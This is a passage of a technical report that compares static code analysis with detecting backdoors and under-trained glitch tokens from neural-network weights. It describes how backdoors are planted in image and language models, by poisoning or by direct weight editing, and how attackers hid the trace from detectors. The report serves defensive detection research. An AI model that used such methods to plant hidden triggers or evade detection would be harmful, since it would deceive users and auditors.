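# Finding defects in a neural network from its weights, compared with static analysis of code

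## How static analyzers find bugs in code, and what a network offers instead

A static analyzer searches program code for known kinds of mistakes without running it. It can warn that a program may read past the end of an array, or may open a file and never close it, and it can point to the line. A trained neural network is also software that people download, pass on and build into products, but its behavior comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers learned in training rather than written by hand. Researchers have tried to inspect the weights directly for signs of a defect, usually a hidden behavior that somebody planted. Static analysis of code is a natural comparison for these attempts because it is old and its limits are well understood. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) traces the use of static analysis in compilers to the early 1960s.

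### A file that stays open

The following function, in the language C, has a mistake of the kind that analyzers find.

```c
void save(int ready) {
    FILE *f = fopen("log.txt", "w");
    if (f == NULL) return;
    if (!ready) return;
    fputs("done", f);
    fclose(f);
}
```

The function `save` opens a file for writing, returns early if the open fails or the data is not ready, and otherwise writes a word and closes the file. The bug is in the fourth line, where the function returns with the file still open if `ready` is zero. One such leak does little harm, but a server that calls the function all day will eventually reach its limit on open files. A test will miss the leak unless it calls `save` with `ready` set to zero and someone checks afterwards whether the file was closed.

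Clang, a widely used compiler for C, comes with an analyzer that has a rule for this mistake. Clang's *Checker Developer Manual* explains that the analyzer gives every unknown input a symbol instead of picking a value, then follows each possible path through the program and records what must be true along it. In `save`, `ready` gets a symbol, and there are three paths. On the first, `fopen` fails and there is no file to close. On the second, the file is open and `ready` is zero. On the third, the file is open, `ready` is not zero, and the function reaches `fclose`.

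The checker in LLVM's *SimpleStreamChecker.cpp* (LLVM is the project that includes Clang) records each file's state as Opened after a call to `fopen` and Closed after a call to `fclose`. Once the program can no longer use the file, the checker warns "Opened file is never closed; potential resource leak" if the state is still Opened and the path does not imply that `fopen` failed. Only the path where `ready` is zero meets both conditions.

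All of this depends on names. `fopen` means the same thing in every C program, and the C library's documentation describes what a caller has to do after using it, so a programmer could write the rule once for all of them.

### False alarms, soundness and Rice's theorem

Following paths takes a lot of computation, and an analyzer that does less of it will sometimes warn about a path that can never run. *ESP* (Das, Lerner and Seigle, 2002) gives an example from the compiler gcc. The program opens a file if a flag called `dump` is set, does some unrelated work, and later closes the file if `dump` is set. Because both tests check the same flag, only two of the four combinations of outcomes can occur. A simpler analysis merges its information wherever two branches meet again, so after the first test it records that the file may or may not be open, but not that this depends on `dump`. It then considers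 a run that skips the opening and still reaches `fclose`, and it reports an error that cannot happen. A leak rule like Clang's would also give a false warning, about a run that opens the file and skips the closing.

The remedy is to track two cases separately, one where `dump` is off and the file is not open, and one where `dump` is on and the file is open. Doing this for every condition in a program becomes impractical, since *k* conditions can produce 2<sup>*k*</sup> cases for each statement. Das and colleagues separate cases only where the state of the file differs between them. That was enough to prove that all 646 calls to one printing function in gcc, a program of 140,000 lines, write to valid, open files.

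A false positive is a warning about an error that cannot occur. An analyzer built for verification is *sound* if it never misses an error of the kind it looks for, even if it produces many false positives. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that the word has nearly the opposite meaning in automated testing, where a tool is called sound when every error it reports is real. This report always uses the verification sense.

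Clang's file rule is deliberately unsound. If a program passes an open file to a function whose code the analyzer cannot see, the checker stops tracking the file and assumes that it is closed elsewhere. One case in *simple-stream-checks.c*, Clang's set of small test programs for the rule, opens a file, passes it to an unknown function called `myfclose` and returns. The expected result is no warning, whether or not `myfclose` closes the file. Users seem to want this behavior. According to *Adapting Static Analysis Tools to Meet User Expectations* (Utture, 2023), most users worry much more about false positives than about missed errors, and they expect fewer than 20% of warnings to be false.

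No amount of engineering can eliminate both kinds of error. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states roughly that no analyzer can correctly answer any interesting question about program behavior for every program in an ordinary programming language. Møller and Schwartzbach show why with a small example. Suppose an analyzer could always determine whether a variable `x` keeps the same value, and it is given a program that sets `x` to 17, runs another program, and sets `x` to 18 once that program stops. The value stays at 17 exactly when the other program never stops, so the analyzer could determine whether an arbitrary program stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that.

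Rice's theorem rules out a tool that always answers yes or no and is always right. A tool may still be possible if it can also answer "don't know", and the challenge is to give that answer rarely on real programs. A verifier stays sound by reporting each "don't know" as a warning, while a bug finder like Clang's often reports nothing in those cases. The theorem does not directly apply to a neural network that passes an input of limited size through a fixed number of layers, because such a network always finishes. Proving things about networks is hard for other reasons.

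### Weights, fine-tunes and adapters

A network consists of layers, and each layer does a simple calculation. It takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*, adds a second list of weights *b*, and applies a fixed function σ to every entry of the result:

*h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

Each row of *W* belongs to one neuron, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* sets how strongly input *j* affects neuron *i*. The result *h* becomes the input to the next layer. Real architectures add other operations, but a model's weights are mainly a stack of such matrices, with anywhere from a few thousand to many billions of entries.

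Nothing in a network's matrices corresponds to a named function like `fopen`. The entry in row 12, column 40 of some layer has no meaning that holds from one network to the next. An attacker can even swap two neurons by exchanging their rows, their entries in *b*, and the matching columns in the next layer. This changes the matrices but leaves the network's function exactly the same. A rule that looks for a particular number in a particular place therefore won't work. A workable rule has to use a property that such swaps preserve, such as the overall size of a matrix's entries.

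Matters improve when the analyst has something to compare with. Many published models are *fine-tunes*: somebody took an existing base model and trained it further on new data, say to answer medical questions. If the base model is available and trustworthy, it can serve as the reference model, and the analyst can subtract its weights from the suspect's and study only the difference,

Δ*W* = *W*<sub>suspect</sub> − *W*<sub>reference</sub>.

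Examining what a fine-tune changed is closer to reviewing an edit to a program than to reading the whole program. Some fine-tunes are distributed as the edit alone. A *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) *adapter* leaves the base model untouched and stores the change to a matrix as the product of two thin ones, Δ*W* = *BA*, up to a scaling factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a full Δ*W* has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they have 65,536 entries. The analyst has far fewer numbers to examine, and they contain everything the fine-tune changed.

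### Backdoors

Suppose a company buys a network that recognizes traffic signs. Before training, someone pasted a small yellow square onto some of the photographs of stop signs and relabeled them as speed limits. The finished network reads ordinary signs correctly, including stop signs, but outputs "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow square. This hidden behavior is a *backdoor*, or *trojan*, and the yellow square is its *trigger*. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works. If the network labels 190 of 200 stop signs with the square as speed limits, the rate is 95%. The company's accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor because they contain no yellow squares.

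The main testbed for finding such backdoors has been TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its test team built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, for tasks ranging from classifying traffic signs to spotting malware. Competing research teams submitted detectors, and NIST, the US standards institute, ran them on models the teams had never seen. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, is dated January 23, 2026.

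An attacker who holds a model's weights can plant a backdoor by editing them directly, without poisoning the training data. Reese and colleagues describe a method for this, BadEdit, which was used on language models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. It needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and its attack success rate is often close to 100%. The trigger in a language model is usually a word or phrase, but it can also be a topic. In another experiment they report, the backdoor responded to the idea of computer science rather than to a fixed string. According to IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, the attacker mainly needs a trigger that is rare in ordinary use, because a common one would harm the model's normal performance and make its users suspicious.

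A leaked file is a clear defect in any program, but a backdoor in a network is harder to distinguish from other faults. A network that keeps misreading one class of sign may have a trojan, or it may just be poorly trained. *Adversarial examples*, inputs tuned after training to make an unpoisoned network fail, add to the difficulty because an adversarial patch looks much like a trigger from the outside. The TrojAI test team tried to keep these cases apart by training models that were as accurate and robust as they could reasonably make them. Even so, Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the program, and many of them turned out to be ordinary misclassification.

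### What the analyst has access to

Methods for finding backdoors differ in what they require the analyst to have.

| Access | What the analyst does with it | Nearest counterpart in software |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Computes properties of the matrices, or of their difference from a reference model | Static analysis |
| Running the model | Feeds in chosen inputs and watches the outputs or the values inside the network | Testing |
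| Training data | Looks for poisoned examples among those that trained the model | None that is close |

Only the first row is strictly weight-level analysis. The second row includes trigger inversion, a search for an input that would activate a backdoor. This search usually uses the weights too, but it requires running the model. The third row requires the training data, which is often unavailable. The TrojAI program largely left out the detection of poisoned data because it assumed a buyer who receives a finished model from a third party and never sees its training data.

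Many "weights only" methods need more than the weights of the model being tested. They also need other models, some known to be clean and some known to be backdoored, to establish what normal weights look like. Reese and colleagues write that fine-tuning all the models from a single source made detection "significantly easier," because a detector could examine each model's difference from that source. This is partly why the TrojAI test team trained its models from scratch whenever it could. The team lacked the resources to do this with the largest architectures, so its language models from the later rounds are all fine-tunes.

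### Scans that do not read the weights

Two other kinds of inspection have similar names. One scans model files for malicious code. The pickle format, a common way to save Python models, allows a file to contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads it. A file scanner looks for those instructions. It would miss the backdoor in the sign reader, because that file contains only numbers and the backdoor is encoded in them.

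The other is checking the source code that trains a model, which is ordinary static analysis. Bhuiyan, Prowell and colleagues, in *Shifting Left for Machine Learning*, ran an analyzer called Bandit on 278 open-source machine-learning projects and removed the false positives by hand. That left 3,964 security weaknesses, which they sorted into 22 types from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public catalogue of recurring weaknesses in software and hardware. About 24% were in code that trains models and about 40% in code that tests them. The most frequent type was the use of a potentially dangerous function, such as a call that loads a pickle file. These findings matter for the security of the computer that runs the code, but they have little bearing on the trained network, since a flawless training script will still produce a backdoored model from poisoned data.

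An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the architecture, for instance in a doctored layer type. This changes the code, and Reese and colleagues left such backdoors out of their program because a buyer can fairly easily compare the network's definition with the published design.

### Measuring a detector

A detector usually gives each model a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a model counts as backdoored. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean models that score above it. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but also raises the false positive rate, so a single pair of detection and false positive rates describes the detector at only one threshold.

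The usual summary across all settings is the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots the share of backdoors caught against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. TrojAI began with a different measure, cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Reese and colleagues recount that the teams then spent much of their effort adjusting the confidence of their answers, clipping extreme values to avoid the worst penalties, and that the program switched to AUC.

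One weakness of AUC is that it does not depend on how common backdoors are. About half the models in TrojAI had one. In a public collection of 10,000 models with 10 backdoored ones, a detector that caught 9 of the 10 at a false positive rate of 5%, a respectable result in most of this research, would also flag about 500 clean models. About 98% of its warnings would be false. That is the figure to compare with the 20% that users of code analyzers tolerate, because both are shares of warnings, whereas the 5% false positive rate is a share of clean models.

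## Fixed rules for known patterns in the weights

Programmers call the simplest static checks lint rules. A lint rule looks for one stated pattern in one kind of place, such as an assignment in an `if` condition where the programmer probably meant a comparison. Some checks on neural networks are about as simple. They compute a number from a particular matrix and compare it with a threshold, without first training a detector on good and bad models. Two of these checks come with an explanation of why the pattern appears. One finds planted backdoors in image classifiers, and the other finds pieces of text that a language model never learned to process.

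### Why a backdoor inflates one row

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class from a list of features *z*. Its matrix *W* has one row per class, and the score for class *i* comes from multiplying row *W*<sub>*i*</sub> by *z*. In many image networks the features come from a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so no entry of *z* is negative.

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, used this property to predict what a backdoor does to the last layer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, training on one labeled image changes every row:

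*W*<sub>*i*</sub> ← *W*<sub>*i*</sub> + η(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)*z*

Here η is the learning rate, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the network gives to class *i*, and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for all others. The bracket is positive only for the labeled class. The update adds a multiple of *z* to that class's row, which can only raise its entries, and subtracts a multiple of *z* from every other row.

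In training on clean data, images of speed-limit signs add to the "speed limit" row of a traffic-sign classifier, and all other images subtract from it. Suppose an attacker pastes a yellow square onto signs of every kind and relabels them all as speed limits. A yield sign with a small square on it still has most of the features of a yield sign, so the network might give "speed limit" a probability of only 0.1. Training on this image then adds 0.9η*z* to the speed-limit row and subtracts the same total from the other rows. Over the whole of training, the speed-limit row receives positive contributions from every class, while each other row receives them only from its own. The speed-limit row's weights should therefore be higher on average than those of the other rows.

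Row sums are also suitable to measure, because swapping two neurons in the layer below only reorders the entries within each row.

### Dixon's Q-test

The analyst adds up each row and checks whether the largest sum stands apart from the rest. Fields and colleagues do this with Dixon's Q-test, an old statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample:

*Q* = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

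Take a network with five classes and row sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.1. The gap at the top is 3.1 − 1.2 = 1.9 and the full range is 3.1 − 0.9 = 2.2, so *Q* = 1.9/2.2 = 0.86. For five values, the critical value is 0.642 at 90% confidence, 0.710 at 95% and 0.821 at 99%. The network fails the check even at the strictest level, and the class with the sum of 3.1 is the suspected target. (Fields and colleagues use row averages, which give the same *Q* because averaging divides every sum by the same number.)

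The critical values are based on the assumption that the sums in a clean network follow a normal distribution, which training does not guarantee. Anyone who has clean models can set the threshold from the sums in those models instead.

### Results on image classifiers

The main test used 676 models from an early TrojAI set, covering seven families of architectures. Of these models, 174 were backdoored. Some triggers were small polygons of one color, and others were Instagram filters, which alter the whole image.

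In the paper, the rule detects 98% of networks trojaned with polygon triggers, with under 4% false positives, at a threshold of 0.38. A stricter threshold of 0.492 lowers the false positive rate to 1% and still catches 92%. Filter triggers were harder to detect. The paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% at 9% false positives, but its table gives a miss rate of 16%, and Fields and colleagues' poster on the same work reports 85% detected, which is close to the table's figure. All these rates may be a little optimistic, since the thresholds were chosen using the same models they were tested on. They are still very good for a method that needs no data, no other models and no run of the network.

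On networks that classify 43 kinds of German traffic sign, the rule used *Q* to separate all 40 backdoored models from all 20 clean ones. The target row stood out whether the target class had 210 training images or 2,250, so the rule was not just detecting how common a class was.

One of its failures involved an attack called TrojanNN, which starts from a finished network, designs a trigger that strongly excites certain neurons, and retrains only part of the network. Fields and colleagues found that the target row was a clear outlier in the face and speech recognition models they examined, but not in a model that estimates age. In the age model, the attack raised the target row and the other rows fell, but the target had started out unusually low and did not end up on top. The method could not detect that rise, but an analyst with the clean original for comparison could have.

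The argument depends on non-negative features, a single target class, and a trigger that works on inputs of every class. If the attacker puts yellow squares only on stop signs, the speed-limit row gains extra contributions from one class instead of all of them, so there is much less reason to expect an outlier.

An attacker can also suppress the pattern. Fields and colleagues added a penalty during training that kept the target row's average close to the others. This hid the outlier but lowered accuracy on clean images from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. It also left a new trace by shifting a large group of weights in the target row to the same small negative value. Freezing the last layer of a clean network and training the backdoor into the earlier layers hid the outlier too, again with some loss of accuracy. Row sums can also change without any training.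 In a plain ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the sums but not the function, so two networks that behave identically can have different values of *Q*.

### The same rule on language models of code

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, tried the rule on a different kind of network. They used nine pretrained models from the CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeT5+ families, fine-tuned to detect vulnerable code or to judge whether two pieces of code are clones. The attacker had poisoned 2–5% of the training examples. The trigger was either a renamed variable or a line of dead code, such as a check that always passes. It made the model label vulnerable code as safe or unrelated code as a clone. Most of these backdoors worked well, with attack success rates between 93% and 99% for renamed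 variables.

Dixon's test doesn't work here because each task has only two classes, so the gap at the top equals the full range and *Q* is always 1. Hussain and colleagues instead plotted the distribution of weights in each of the two rows and looked for a shift between them. They found none in any of the 27 backdoored models. To make the backdoor easier to find, they then froze all the pretrained weights in four models and trained only the classifier, so that the backdoor had to be stored there. The renamed-variable trigger still worked on 61–74% of inputs, but they again saw no shift.

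Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread a backdoor over more weights, and that code triggers are subtler than image filters and need smaller changes. The frozen models are evidence against spreading, because only their classifier could change. A simpler explanation is that the rule's conditions don't hold. Language models of this kind typically pass both positive and negative features to their last layer, so adding a multiple of *z* to a row need not raise the row's sum. With two classes, the target also gets extra contributions from only one other class.

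The result is therefore weak evidence about whether these models contain some other trace. More discouragingly, the same group compared clean and poisoned versions of CodeBERT and found no significant differences in the weights and biases of the attention layers, according to the literature review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024).

### Tokens that training never reached

Unlike backdoors, most software bugs are accidental. Language models also have accidental defects that show up in their weights. A program called a tokenizer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, before the model reads it. Each token has its own row in an *embedding matrix*, and the network receives only this row. Developers usually build the vocabulary separately from the model, using a smaller collection of text. A string that is common in that collection can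 get its own token yet almost never appear in the model's training data.

Such tokens, called *glitch tokens*, can make a model behave strangely. The best-known one is "SolidGoldMagikarp". *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

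Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed how to find these tokens from the weights. A language model has an input embedding matrix and an output matrix, which also has one row per token and scores how likely each token is to come next. In most of the models they examined, these are separate matrices. An input row then gets a training signal only when its token appears in the text. The one other influence on it is *weight decay*, a standard part of training that shrinks weights slightly at each step. After *T* steps, the length of an unused row is

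‖*e*<sub>*T*</sub>‖ = ‖*e*<sub>0</sub>‖ × (1 − η<sub>1</sub>λ)(1 − η<sub>2</sub>λ) … (1 − η<sub>*T*</sub>λ),

where η<sub>*t*</sub> is the learning rate at step *t* and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0004 and λ = 0.1, each step keeps 99.996% of the length. That sounds harmless, but after 100,000 such steps less than 2% is left. The rule is simply to rank tokens by the length of their input row and look at the shortest.

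Some models are *tied*, meaning that they use one matrix for both purposes. An unused row then keeps changing, because each training step lowers the scores of tokens that did not come next. Tokens that never come next all get nearly the same push, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. For these models, the analyst averages the rows of a few tokens known to be unused, giving a reference vector *u*, and computes each token's cosine distance from it:

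1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖)

A distance near zero means that the token's row *e* points the same way as the unused ones. This version is less automatic because it requires tokens known to be unused, though a developer can plan for that. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of tokenizers for code, reserves three tokens that never appear in training and uses Land and Bartolo's software as its main measure of how a tokenizer affects the trained model.

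### From candidates to confirmed defects

A short row suggests that a token is under-trained but doesn't prove it, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that would make the model repeat an ordinary token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. Some of their results are below.

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
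|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 999 | 49 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The differences between models mostly fit the explanation. GPT-NeoX has few because its developers built the tokenizer from the dataset they trained the model on. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has four times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 Medium.

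Land and Bartolo did their most careful check on OLMo v1.7, a model whose training data is public. The weight-based scores correlated closely with how often each token appeared in training, even among common tokens. They also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 suitable tokens. It confirmed 191, of which 175 (about 92%) were among the 993 candidates on the shortlist.

About 82% of the shortlisted tokens went unconfirmed, far above the 20% of false warnings that users of code analyzers accept. The rate is high partly because the shortlist always contains 2% of the vocabulary, however many defects there are. The repetition test is also strict, so some of the rejected tokens can still cause trouble. There were no false positives at the most suspicious end of the ranking.

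Sometimes the cause can be traced to the tokenizer's training data. This data is public for StarCoder2, a family of code models, and Land and Bartolo found that several long, useless tokens came from a single document. The document repeated "Lorem ipsum" without spaces to demonstrate how long a Java variable name can be.

### Later audits

The defect still occurs in public models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, scanned 291 public model repositories for input rows shorter than 10<sup>−6</sup>, compared with lengths near 1 for ordinary rows. They downloaded only the embedding tables and tokenizers and counted only tokens that real text can produce. None of the 101 tied models had such a row, but 67 of the 190 untied ones did. This difference is expected from the mechanism, since a tied row never stops receiving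 updates.

The decay formula could be tested numerically on one model, OLMoE, because its training settings are public. The formula implies that an unused row should have shrunk by a factor of roughly 200 to 500 billion. Of the 251 near-zero rows, 250 have lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, in line with the formula. None of the 251 tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data.

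Liu and colleagues also found that these rows can do more damage than garbling a reply. Some newer language models replace part or all of the usual attention mechanism with gated layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text. If such a model is trained further on text containing a near-zero token, the correction to that token's row can be more than 10<sup>30</sup> times larger than normal. Standard training code limits the size of corrections by dividing them by their overall length, which it computes from the sum of their squares. Here the square overflows to infinity, so the division turns the correction for every weight in the model into zero, without an error message. When Liu and colleagues continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, they lost about 20% of the steps this way. Of the 38 untied models with gated layers in their survey, 20 contained tokens that could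 cause this.

The row-length rule depends on how the developers applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output matrix. In v1.7, the unused rows had shrunk almost to zero. OLMo 2's developers exempted the input embeddings from decay to keep training stable (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026, *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*). An unused row in OLMo 2 should therefore stay near its initial size, and a scan for near-zero rows would miss it.

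The rule can also miss rare tokens that received a little training. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, Finke found about 936 tokens with very short input rows. As expected, these include reserved tokens and byte values that never appear in valid text. But many tokens from Chinese gambling and adult websites have unusually long rows, and the models often fail to translate them.

The output matrix of the same model gives a different result. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) scores each token by summing the absolute coordinates of its output row along the matrix's main directions, which is in effect another measure of the row's size. Chinese lottery phrases and a well-known glitch token rank near the bottom. The rule flags 2% to 5% of the vocabulary in the three models tested, but nobody has yet measured how many of those tokens are defective.

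Neither rule covers everything now called a glitch token. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. The models failed at least one task on between 11.9% and 19.5% of their tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B that means 22,026 tokens, about 40 times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Many of these failures probably have little to do with missing training data, since a word can appear often in the training data and the model can still miscount its letters. *GlitchPatch* repaired 85% of the failing tokens without changing the model, by replacing each one with other tokens that spell the same text.

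### Rules that start from a mechanism

The last-layer rule and the row-length rule both come from knowing how training produces the defect. The update formula for the last layer implies that the target class will have the largest row sum. The formula for weight decay shows which matrix and row will be affected, and roughly how long the row will be. Someone can therefore write either rule before anyone has seen a faulty example, just as they could write Clang's file rule from the documentation of `fopen`.

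Deriving a pattern also indicates when a rule based on it should fail. The derivation for the last layer gives no reason to expect an outlier in a two-class model with signed features, and according to the decay formula, exempting the embeddings from decay will remove the near-zero rows. A catalogue of weight-level defects could record such conditions next to each pattern. But for most backdoors, nobody has derived where the trace should be, so many detectors learn their patterns from collections of clean and backdoored models instead.

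## Classifiers trained on the weights of clean and backdoored models

Researchers use the term *meta-classifier* for a classifier that learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones, because its input is another model or numbers computed from one. The simplest kind reads only the weights, without running the model.

### From a collection of models to a score

Training such a classifier requires a collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes such collections, or *model zoos*, as the empirical foundation for all research that treats weights as data. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, built an early one with the help of volunteers, who trained small networks on their home computers. In it, 41,000 networks imitate simple machines with eight on/off inputs and eight outputs. Another 41,000 imitate the same machines with a backdoor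 that inverts the next three outputs after a secret sequence of three commands. Each network has 4,364 weights.

Clemens used all the weights as features, written out in a fixed order. For each machine, Clemens trained standard classifiers on 800 clean and 800 backdoored networks and tested them on networks not used in training. For three of the five machines, the best classifier was right 99% or 100% of the time. The best classifier reached 71% on the fourth machine and only 55% on the fifth, where guessing gives 50%, and Clemens had no explanation for the result on the fifth.

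Using every weight as an input to the detector becomes impractical for larger networks. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million weights, while a collection often has only a few hundred models. With so many inputs and so few examples, the detector will find many accidental differences between the clean and backdoored models. Many detectors therefore reduce each *tensor* (an array of weights, such as one layer's matrix) to a few summary numbers.

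Reese and colleagues describe the features that a team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) used in TrojAI. These include the mean, the standard deviation, a histogram, several norms, which measure the overall size of the entries, and *kurtosis*, which measures how extreme the most extreme values are. Suppose a tensor has 1,000 normally distributed weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, and an attacker sets ten of them to 0.5. The mean rises only to 0.005 and the standard deviation to 0.07, but the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 25. Few real backdoors are this crude, but different changes will show up in different statistics.

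Another feature, the *stable rank*, estimates how many directions a matrix really uses:

stable rank = ‖*W*‖<sub>F</sub><sup>2</sup> / ‖*W*‖<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>

The stable rank of a matrix *W* is the sum of its squared entries divided by ‖*W*‖<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>, where ‖*W*‖<sub>2</sub> is the largest factor by which *W* can lengthen a vector. The stable rank is close to 1 if one direction dominates the matrix, which a strong response to a single trigger might cause. The team also used singular values, which describe a matrix's directions in more detail.

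Ten statistics for each of the roughly 60 tensors in a ResNet-18 give a list of about 600 numbers. The team trained random forests and gradient boosting machines, which both combine many decision trees, on such lists. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the kurtosis in layer 7 is above 4. To test a new model, the analyst computes the same statistics, and the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1. *PEFTGuard* (2024) also trains a classifier on labeled examples, but its examples are adapters for language models.

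### Two hidden units in a different order

Summary statistics also avoid a problem with the order of the neurons. Take a network with one input *x* and two hidden units:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(3*x*),  *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(−*x*),  *y* = 2*h*<sub>1</sub> + 5*h*<sub>2</sub>

The network's weights, in order, are (3, −1, 2, 5). Swapping the two hidden units changes the order to (−1, 3, 5, 2). Both versions give the same output for every input, such as 6 for *x* = 1 and 5 for *x* = −1. But a classifier that had learned to treat a large first weight as a sign of a backdoor would flag only the first version.

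This property is called *permutation symmetry*, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) traces it to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. Two hidden units have only two possible orders, but a layer of 512 units has 512!, a number with 1,167 digits. Training that starts from random weights can produce any of these orders. Fine-tunes of the same base model mostly keep the base model's order, so a given position means roughly the same thing in each.

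Clemens's classifiers did well without any correction for the order of the weights. This may be because naive Bayes, the most accurate method on four of the five machines, adds up separate evidence from each weight. If a backdoor changes the overall spread of a layer's weights, that evidence is present whatever order the weights are in.

### Making the order irrelevant

The mean, norm and stable rank of a tensor stay the same however the neurons are arranged, but they discard most of the information in it. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) keeps more of that information by sorting all the weights of a tensor from smallest to largest. The sorted list contains every value and is the same for every ordering of the neurons.

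Sorting loses the information about which weights belong together. A matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) and one with rows (3, 3) and (0, 0) both become the list (0, 0, 3, 3). The first matrix passes on two features separately and has a stable rank of 2. The second adds the features together in one neuron, has only zero weights for the other, and has a stable rank of 1. Sorting would also rule out the last-layer rule of Fields and colleagues, which depends on which weights share a row.

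A third approach builds the symmetry into the classifier. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) introduced *equivariant* layers, for which reordering the neurons of the input network reorders the layer's output in the same way and changes nothing else. Averaging the final layer's output over the neurons then gives a result that does not depend on their order.

This restriction greatly reduces what the classifier has to learn. In an analysis by a team from SRI International, which Reese and colleagues include, a general quadratic function of three numbers has 13 coefficients. If the function must give the same value for every order of the numbers, only four remain:

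*f*(*x*) = *a* + *b* Σ*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *c* Σ*x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup> + *d* (Σ*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

For 1,000 numbers, there are still only four coefficients, compared with 1,001,001 without the restriction.

*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) calls networks of this kind the state of the art for learning from the weights of simple feedforward networks. Their results on backdoors are mixed. SRI's version could not process ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 raw weights in its graphics card's 24 GB of memory, so the team usually gave it histograms instead. On a set of small malware classifiers, it reached an AUC of 0.80 with raw weights and 0.67 with histograms. ICSI reached 0.99 on the same task with hand-picked statistics. SRI's networks also ignored the order of the layers so that the team could apply them to new architectures, and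 the team suspects this reduced their accuracy.

More recent designs do better. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) trained 200 ResNet-18s with each of three backdoor attacks and compared several ways of telling them from clean ones. A graph network, which represents each neuron as a node and repeatedly updates it with information from the nodes it connects to, had an AUC of 0.98 on one attack but only 0.45 and 0.55 on the others. Simple layer statistics scored at least 0.986 on all three. The best method was a hierarchical network, which scored at least 0.999. It first merges the neurons of each layer into a single node, which shrinks the graph from 1.4 million connections to 50.

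A classifier with a very high AUC can still miss many backdoored models at a particular threshold. On the attack where the layer statistics had an AUC of 0.986, the classifier that used them detected only 78% of the backdoored models.

Like reordering neurons, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the network's function unchanged. In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognize which of six shapes a small network encodes, using only its weights. A classifier that ignored neuron order was right 96.7% of the time on the original weights, but only 20.0% of the time, close to chance, after the researchers reordered and rescaled the neurons. Scaling each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and adjusting its outgoing weight to compensate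 gave 95.0% accuracy on both versions. The task did not involve backdoors, but an attacker could rescale a backdoored network in the same way.

### A linear classifier

Huster and colleagues asked whether a very simple classifier, which multiplies each weight by a coefficient and adds up the results, would be enough to tell backdoored models from clean ones. They trained a separate classifier for each architecture and left out tensors whose size varies between models, such as the last layer when the number of classes differs. The full method has six steps.

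1. **Subtract a reference model.** If all the models are fine-tunes of one base model, replace each tensor by its difference from the base model's tensor.
2. **Normalize.** Divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
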